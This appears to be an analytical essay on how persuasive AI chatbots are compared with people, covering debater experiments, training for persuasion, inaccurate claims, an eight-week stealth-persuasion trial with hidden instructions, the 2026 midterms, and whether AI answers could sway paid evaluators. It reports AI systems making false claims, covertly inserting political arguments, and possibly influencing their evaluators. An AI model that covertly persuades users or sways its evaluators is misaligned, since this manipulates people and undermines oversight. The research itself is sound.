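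The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters, and the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
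|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The tournament had four rounds and 1,154 contestants, of whom roughly the top tenth qualified. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten positions, picking those they thought they could argue best, and each spent about eight paid hours on research.

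Even the random laypeople, who had no training and earned £12 an hour, had an effect of 4.7 pp. This is many times the average that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact close to a general election. The laypeople's listeners were also being paid, and were discussing policies rather than a presidential candidate. The near-zero effects of campaigns are therefore a poor guide to how far an ordinary person can shift someone's views under favorable conditions.

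Human persuaders within each group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points in their individual effects. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for one of the debaters after extra coaching, while AI averaged 13.9 points in the same two experiments. The statistical model pulls each individual estimate toward its group's average, which makes these estimates conservative. Without this adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

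Someone who had seen only the human results could have inferred a ceiling near 10 percentage points, because people stayed below that level even with prizes, practice and years of competition. The low variation in effects among the presidential ads that Coppock and colleagues studied could mislead in the same way.

The comparison covers typed conversation between strangers. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared arguments. Experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than these groups, and so might a friend the listener already trusts.

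### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI, as chess players have learned from programs that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practiced against the AI, read its instructions, and saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

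The debaters then wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. AI's lead over them was 6.0 pp in the experiment before the coaching and 4.1 pp in the one after it. (The 4.6 pp in the table comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.)

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 pp, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was also 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted one, although its conversations had about as many turns.

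This tie is evidence against the idea that AI has found a psychological trick that people cannot resist. For the same amount of text, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion debater, and its advantage came from how much it could write in the time available. That advantage is still real, because AI systems can write 300 relevant words in a second and no amount of training would let a human do the same.

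### Differences between listeners

AI's lead fell from 7.0 pp among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue to 5.4 pp among those at the 75th. This fits the informational view, but the drop was less than a quarter, so ordinary differences in knowledge gave people only modest protection. The issues were also general policy questions, and few participants are likely to have had expert knowledge of them.

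Starting opinions made a larger difference. AI led by 8.7 pp among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 pp at the 75th, though people who already agreed had less room to move. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of human persuaders.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

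### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

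The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Participants rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. But canvassers normally work face to face, where a smile or an awkward silence may help them. Giving a few pence from an unexpected bonus is also a small sacrifice.

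In an earlier related project, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked people to sign one of eight real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Neither experiment included human persuaders, but the effects were similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier studies of canvassing and direct messages.

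The ways of arguing that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, instructions to provide facts about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Much of the effect on signing therefore came from mobilizing existing supporters, as campaigns have long done.

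The second experiment also weakly suggests a limit on action. Eight strategies raised petition signing by 16.2 to 23.7 pp, and a strategy that could draw on all the others beat the best single one by only 2.5 pp. These results would be expected if persuaders of any style were approaching a limit on how many people will sign a petition that day, but also if the eight strategies made the models behave in similar ways.

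### Earlier ties and comparisons with campaign ads

However, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. AI's average advantage was 0.02 SD, which could easily be due to chance.

The results vary a lot around the average, and the researchers estimate that about 76 percent of this variation was more than sampling error. Their search ended in May 2025, and five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already several years old. Seven of the 12 involve single written messages, where AI's speed is no advantage because the human authors could take their time. The meta-analysis reasonably summarizes early systems, but it does not contradict the later results.

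Nearly half of its participants came from one project, in which a team that included Kalla had found AI conversations and campaign ads about equally persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le, all from that team, then repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They randomly assigned Americans to watch a short video of someone arguing for a policy, chat with one of four AI systems, or receive a placebo. The video raised the share who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI systems raised it by an average of 20.3.

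On a second issue, opposition to a higher minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 pp for an ad and 13.6 pp for AI. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed the ad's viewers a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate from their earlier project. On both issues, the ad lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so the difference reflects the amount of persuasion as well as its quality. The comparison is still useful to campaigns, which choose between whole ads and whole conversations.

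A second experiment tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 persuaded people who disagreed with the position each model argued for. Claude had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok the smallest, at 11.8. The models differed from each other more than most of the human persuaders in the British experiments did.

Voting intentions for president moved less. In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one candidate or the other before elections in three countries. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of ads in experiments from 2016 and 2020. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports larger effects in Canada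 and Poland, and double-digit effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure.

Chen and colleagues point out that the fourfold comparison is indirect, because the ad results come from other participants in other settings. The differences within the study are better evidence about ceilings. AI moved people least on a choice between two famous candidates and much more on a ballot measure, as Kalla and Broockman found for human campaigns. A better persuader raised the effect on both kinds of question but did not remove the difference between them.

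All of these conversations took place in writing. Ethan Busby and colleagues tested speech instead, in an experiment described in Dolan (2026), *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. About 4,300 American adults talked by phone with an AI about spending on either defense or aid to the poor. The gender of the AI's voice made no overall difference, and people's views moved more on defense than on aid to the poor. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, adds that the calls moved people toward the AI's position on average, lasted two to three minutes, and used GPT-4o.

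The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether AI is more persuasive than people on the phone. There is reason to expect a smaller lead than in writing, where AI lost its lead when it had to work at human speed, because an AI caller has to speak at about the same pace as a human.

### Larger models and training for persuasion

If AI already persuades better than expert humans, the next question is how much more persuasive it can become. For single written messages, making models larger had almost stopped increasing their persuasiveness.

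Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In their 2025 experiments with 19 language models, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making an AI system more persuasive, including scale (measured by the amount of computation in a model's initial training) and post-training (the later training that turns a language model into an assistant). The table shows the gains. For comparison, typical effects were about 7 to 11 percentage points.

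| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| 10 times more computation (predicted) | 1.6 pp |
| 100 times more computation (predicted) | 3.2 pp |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.5 pp |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | 2.3 pp |
| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 pp |

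The gain from scale is logarithmic, so each further 1.6 percentage points requires ten times as much computation. The gains never stop completely, but they soon require very large amounts of computation. Among commercial models, differences in post-training hid any effect of size.

Post-training was cheaper and more effective. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart. They were probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive. OpenAI has not said what it changed, and nothing suggests it was trying to make the model more politically persuasive.

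The persuasion reward model predicts changes in opinion rather than preferences. The researchers trained it on more than 56,000 conversations. At each turn, the AI system drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

The reward model helped the commercial systems much less. The researchers suggest this is because heavily trained models tend to produce very similar drafts, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. They expect that choosing among drafts written in different styles would work better. The smaller gain could instead be an early sign of a ceiling on how far the audience can be persuaded.

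The estimated effect of combining the best model, instructions and training was 15.9 percentage points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These figures are well above the typical results, so the ordinary AI systems in the experiments had not reached the limit of how far people could be persuaded.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made AI more persuasive usually also made it state more factual claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The number of these claims, which they called claim density, explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across the versions they tested. Techniques recommended by psychologists, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less effective than simply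 telling the model to be persuasive.

This pattern extended to later experiments that included humans, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that claim density accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After they adjusted for the number of claims, AI was not significantly more persuasive than humans.

When AI models made more claims, they often made more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of all AI claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive and its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

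The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In the later experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners rarely noticed the false claims, since the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied. People who judge AI answers for a living also make errors, which a later section covers.

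Other results suggest that claim density is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues gave AI systems the same instructions to provide information and found no overall benefit. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok, but they cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change attitudes more than others. Conversations in which the AI suggested a concrete action did change attitudes more, but an AI system may suggest actions mostly to people who are already being persuaded. Claims also did not explain who signed petitions.

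### Diminishing returns and the limits of reading

The experiment with the slowed AI gives the best available estimate of what extra claims achieve, because chance decided which version people met. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the normal one about 37, and their effects differed by 4.2 pp. Suppose that claims caused the whole difference and that each doubling of claims adds the same amount. The number of doublings between 12 and 37 is log₂(37/12), or about 1.6, so the gain per doubling is:

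4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 pp

The gain per claim in this range averages 4.2/25, or 0.17 pp. That is a little over half of the 0.30 pp from the 2025 experiments, where conversations usually contained fewer claims. The drop is consistent with diminishing returns, though a comparison between two different experiments is weak evidence.

Both assumptions behind the 2.6 pp figure are doubtful. Slowing the AI changed more than the number of claims. Listeners also enjoyed those conversations less and felt less understood, although the largest drops were in how much they learned and how strong they found the arguments. Some of the 4.2 pp may therefore be unrelated to claims.

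The debaters' results point to a gain of less than 2.6 pp per doubling of claims. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by a reported 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies that they made about three before it. The normal AI made about 12 times as many and was 6.0 pp more persuasive, or about 1.6 pp per doubling. After coaching, the debaters made fewer than five claims and tied with a slowed AI that made 12. At 2.6 pp per doubling, the AI should have won by more than 3 pp. The debaters evidently persuaded more per claim, perhaps by choosing better claims or by answering what the listener had just written.

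Even so, the calculation shows why reading time could become a limit. The normal AI's 37 claims took about 1,900 words, which an adult reading 240 words a minute would finish in eight minutes. The table extends this to longer conversations, assuming that each doubling still adds 2.6 pp and that each claim takes the same number of words.

| Claims | Extra effect compared with 37 claims | Words to read | Reading time |
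|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 1,900 | 8 minutes |
| 74 | 2.6 pp | 3,800 | 16 minutes |
| 148 | 5.2 pp | 7,600 | 32 minutes |
| 296 | 7.8 pp | 15,300 | 64 minutes |

Each further gain of 2.6 pp takes twice as much reading as the one before. Few people would read for an hour to let a chatbot change their mind about one policy, and those who did would probably start to skim. At some point, more text must stop having any effect because nobody takes it in. AI leads human persuaders because it writes faster, but further gains in writing speed cannot increase that lead forever because people can only read so fast.

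None of this shows where the limit is. Two versions of an AI system give two data points, which fit many different curves. The effect could keep growing slowly well beyond 37 claims or stop growing at 40. No experiment has increased the number of claims until adding more had no further effect.

The limit also depends on why claims persuade, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. If every claim adds a little, the amount a person can read sets the limit. But a long list of claims may work mainly because it is more likely to include the one argument that a given reader finds convincing. An AI system that could predict that argument would need only a few sentences. Readers may also take many claims as a sign of a strong case without reading them closely, in which case reading speed would hardly matter.

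AI systems could also fit more claims into the same number of words. The slowed AI used about 29 words per claim, compared with about 52 for the normal one. At 29 words per claim, the 1,900 words of a normal conversation would hold about 65 claims and take no longer to read, though denser text may be harder to absorb.

The strongest sign of flattening is that newer models have not clearly overtaken the best results of 2025. The AI persuaders that beat the debaters included much more capable models than those in the earlier experiments, yet their average effect of about 13 to 14 pp is below the 15.9 pp estimated for the most persuasive combination a year before. However, the two projects used different policy issues, and the later one did not train any model specifically to persuade. To settle this, researchers would have to test old and new models, including some trained for persuasion, on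 the same questions with the same kind of audience.

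## Whether AI persuasion carries over from paid experiments to ordinary life

The AI systems that out-argued champion debaters had an audience that researchers had paid to read and reply. In ordinary life, a chatbot first needs someone's attention, often on a subject that person would never bring up. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps. People must receive a message, and then they must accept it. For a whole population, the two steps multiply:

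average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Experiments with paid participants set the first factor close to 100 percent and measure the second.

### The cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025; published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026), Chen, Kalla and colleagues used the two steps to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Its two survey experiments are the ones mentioned earlier, in which AI conversations and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. In the first, both immediately raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

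The researchers then spent about $200 on Facebook-style ads inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. A second set of ads offered people $1 to chat. The researchers also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The table compares these methods with YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
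|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The published version puts the top of the chatbot range at $75, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1 percent of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where people look away from ads, but that all of the chatbot's effect would. The 1 percent was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they asked, and they chose it citing the near-zero effects in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments. With the median estimate of 14 percent, the YouTube ad would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. People who choose to open a chat probably pay more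 attention than people waiting for a video to start, so more of the chatbot's effect should survive, but nobody has measured how much more.

The low response rate is easier to establish than the price. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (less than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Newer models would win more because they are more persuasive than the ones tested, but they still wouldn't persuade the roughly 99 percent of people who never start a conversation.

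### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in passing

A company that already runs a popular chatbot could reach people without recruiting them, by changing the chatbot's standing instructions so that it slips political arguments into conversations about other things. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok did a clumsy version of this when it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

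Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. After four weeks, in which participants' trust in the chatbot rose slightly, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

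- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

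All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The researchers chose basic income because it gets little public attention, has supporters in both parties, and can be mentioned naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD toward the side the chatbot argued for, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. For a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively. The stealth effect showed no sign of growing in weekly surveys.

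The chatbot itself was capable of persuading people. In a separate test before the experiment, one open conversation with either of the two models it used moved views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation.

Many participants never saw the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, and by the end 60 percent had encountered at least one mention. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

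### How much of the gap delivery explains

Some mentions of basic income did not argue the side the chatbot was supposed to take. Counting only conversations that did, assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by this share gives the effect on the people whom the argument reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

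(The published figure uses unrounded numbers.) The overt conversation had about 10.6 times the effect of stealth persuasion, and the gap now splits into two factors:

0.36 / 0.034 = (0.068 / 0.034) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3

If failed delivery had been the only problem, the stealth group should have moved about half as much as the overt group, or 0.18 SD. It moved less than a fifth of that, because the messages that did arrive were also only about a fifth as effective as those in the overt group.

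The factor of five is imprecise. The confidence interval for the effect on those reached runs from zero to 0.136 SD, so the true factor could be as low as 2.6 or much higher. The factor also reflects at least two differences between the treatments. Overt conversations contained more argument, with a median of 212 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 54 in stealth conversations. The overt group also answered right after its conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks before answering.

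A further analysis gives a rough idea of how much the time between conversation and survey matters. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD.

| Comparison | Effect | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth, everyone assigned | 0.034 SD | |
| Stealth, people reached | 0.068 SD | 2.0 times |
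| Stealth, people reached, with a recent opening | 0.14 SD | 2.1 times |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 2.6 times |

On this reading, delivery, fading and the brevity of the messages each contributed a factor of about two. The third row is the least reliable, because the researchers did not plan that analysis in advance and because people who talk to a chatbot about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

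Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who received more persuasion showed a larger effect. They used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger. The experiment was too small, though, to detect the difference expected if every conversation added the same amount, which was about 0.03 SD (0.05 against 0.02). The result does count against the idea that a second or third mention makes a dramatic difference.

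An earlier trial on the same platform found an intermediate effect. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions either to stress the benefits of social media for mental health or to be balanced, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, but the effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was close to zero after nine weeks. So hidden persuasion had a moderate effect when people were sure to discuss the subject, though the comparison with basic income is inexact because the topics differ.

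### Users' reactions and the limits of the experiment

Participants partly noticed the attempt to persuade them. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on bias, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably differ. A company that tried stealth persuasion in a commercial chatbot might therefore lose some customers, and outside auditors could detect it by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers became more political.

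People noticed the attempt to persuade them far more in the overt conversation. They rated that chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. The overt conversation still moved their views ten times as far as stealth persuasion did, so recognizing an attempt at persuasion evidently doesn't prevent it from working.

The experiment made persuasion easier in some ways by using an easy topic, paying people to chat often, and steering them toward economics. But it may understate what a determined company could do, because the instructions were deliberately restrained, nobody trained the models to be more persuasive, and participants had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information. Twelve weeks is also short compared with the years of viewing behind the effects of Fox News. The effect after eight weeks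 was so small that the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up on whether it lasted.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Two writers have argued that the same weakness appears in the wider world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuading people the "easy" part and again argues that it is harder to get their attention and to shift views they already hold. Simon also calls AI persuasion very cheap, at least in theory, citing the estimate of $48 to $75 per voter for chatbots against $100 for ordinary campaigning. That cost advantage depends on the pessimistic assumption about ads described above.

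Simon wrote two months before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Two weeks after them, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were really a superhuman persuader, the results should have shown it. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Tadepalli writes that Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost badly, but Deck's 90 percent refers to the number of ads, not the money. Tadepalli is still right that the spending leaned Republican, since *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), an earlier count from September, found that most of the ads and most of the spending favored Republicans.

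According to the headline of Javaid (2026), AI-generated political ads "didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere." James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often imitated in fake AI videos, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

These are ordinary ads made with AI tools, and they have little to do with the experiments in the previous section. The research on AI conversations doesn't imply that they should work better than other ads, which have almost no effect close to a general election. The $187 million is also little more than 1 percent of what the 2024 election cycle cost.

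Text messages are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that use campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of text conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7 percent of the voters targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

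Figures from a 2026 court election in Wisconsin are similar. The group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and that over 10,000, or about 1 percent, had responded. If the chatbot had changed the votes of one in ten of those who replied, which would be a remarkable success for any persuader, it would have won about 1,000 votes, or less than 0.1 percent of the people it texted. That effect would be too small to detect in the election result.

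Tadepalli considers the polls the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, the side that used them most should have beaten its polls. He writes that polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The national polling error was slightly larger. Polls in the final three weeks gave Democrats an average lead of about 9 points, and they won by about 14, according to Morris (2026), *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Morris attributes most of the error to pollsters' guesses about who would vote. Kellner (2026), in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributes about half of it to a large swing among young voters. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos says in Stevenson (2026), *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, that a gap between polls and results can also reflect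 late events.

Comparing polls with election results cannot reveal a one-point effect in either direction when the polls are off by five points and the causes are in dispute. The comparison would also miss any persuasion that happened before the final polls, since they would already reflect it. And nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the AI ads.

The midterm results make it unlikely that AI moved the national vote by many points toward the party that used it most. An effect the size of the one in the basic income experiment would be hard to detect in those results, so not seeing one is almost no evidence against it. Velez and colleagues note that an effect of that size could still matter in a close race.

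### Influence operations and election questions

The evidence from foreign propaganda has a similar weakness. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations failed to reach people, so the report doesn't show how persuasive the posts would have been to readers. It dates from 2024, before the models that beat expert debaters, and covers only the operations OpenAI detected. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed any minds, which is a reasonable guess, but he offers no measurement.

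People may increasingly give chatbots the chance to persuade them by asking about politics. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans now ask chatbots about elections, and that the chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. These questions are still a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent. People who ask may also be unusually interested in politics and so harder to sway.

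### The delivery limit and evaluators

Few voters receive any given persuasive message, which protects them from its influence. But companies pay evaluators to read the answers they compare, and the task itself brings up the subject. Close to 100 percent of evaluators therefore receive the message, and the exceptions are those who skim.

This alone would make only a modest difference. Full delivery would have doubled the stealth effect in the basic income experiment, but only to 0.068 SD. However, much of what made the delivered messages weak doesn't apply to evaluators. They read a whole answer on the subject they are judging, while the stealth group read a remark or two in a conversation about something else, and they judge it before any effect can fade. Their situation is closer to the overt conversation, or to the social media trial, in which researchers paid people to discuss the subject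 and the effect was 0.17 SD.

The comparison is also weaker because most answers that evaluators see do not argue at length for a contested position. Someone comparing two summaries of a report, or two fixes for a broken spreadsheet, is not reading anything like a 200-word case for basic income. An answer can still make a wrong conclusion look well supported, but none of these experiments measured that kind of persuasion. Evaluators also usually have a second answer to compare with the first, and their job is to look for faults.

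Their preferences may even discourage the most obvious kind of persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated an openly persuasive reply to each of 437 opening messages from participants, then used a publicly available reward model to compare these replies with the stealth chatbot's original ones. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher on average, and 0.76 SD higher when the openly persuasive reply brought up basic income. A system trained on such scores would learn not to lecture people who had asked about something else. The test did not include neutral replies, so it cannot show whether a brief persuasive aside lowers a reply's score.

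## Whether evaluators hold settled views or form answers on the spot

The argument for a ceiling assumes that evaluators, like voters, have settled views that resist persuasion. But someone comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject may have had no opinion about it before reading them. Pollsters have long faced the same problem, because people usually answer survey questions even when they have never considered the subject, as is often the case.

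### Unstable answers and non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping coins. Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion.

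People's first answers predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third ones better. Converse concluded that some people have fixed opinions and most of the rest answer at random. If 30 percent have fixed opinions and 70 percent guess, half of the guessers (35 percent of everyone) will repeat their answer by chance, so 65 percent of people will look consistent.

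This "black and white" model almost perfectly fit one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of Americans had a real opinion on that question. The model fit the other questions less well, probably because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. People give them when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked about a law that did not exist, and many people still gave an opinion. According to *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick 2002), survey researchers usually presume a more charitable explanation, that people without an opinion put together a reasonable one from related beliefs. For example, someone who distrusts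 the federal government has some reason to oppose an unknown federal law.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser documented many cases in which the order or wording of questions changed the answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73 percent were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Wording can matter even when the choice is logically the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or "allow" them.

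### Sampling from mixed considerations

In May 1987, a teacher told a survey interviewer that the country needed to spend much more on government services because its schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that the teacher held both opinions and a different one came to mind each time, so neither answer was random or insincere.

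Their theory describes how people answer a question in three steps:

1. Most people hold a mixture of considerations, or reasons for favoring one side or the other.
2. The question brings some of these to mind. Chance plays a part, but people are more likely to recall things they have thought about recently.
3. They average the considerations that came to mind and choose the answer that fits best.

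Suppose someone has 6 considerations for a policy and 4 against, and one drawn at random decides each answer. This person will support the policy 60 percent of the time and has a 52 percent chance (0.6² + 0.4²) of giving the same answer in two interviews. Someone with real and unchanging opinions can therefore be almost as inconsistent as someone who answers by flipping a coin.

If this person reads three new considerations against the policy, the expected share of answers in favor falls to 6/13, or 46 percent. A better-informed person with 60 considerations for and 40 against also starts at 60 percent, but the same three considerations lower the share only to 60/103, or 58 percent. So far, the result resembles the Bayesian arithmetic described earlier.

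In the second step, a consideration can gain influence just by being recent, whatever its quality. The Bayesian account leaves this effect out. The table shows what happens if each of the three new considerations is 3 or 10 times as likely to come to mind as an old one. These multiples are invented to illustrate the theory.

| Expected share of answers in favor | 6 for, 4 against | 60 for, 40 against |
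|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 60% | 60% |
| After reading three considerations against | 46% | 58% |
| If each is 3 times as likely to come to mind | 32% | 55% |
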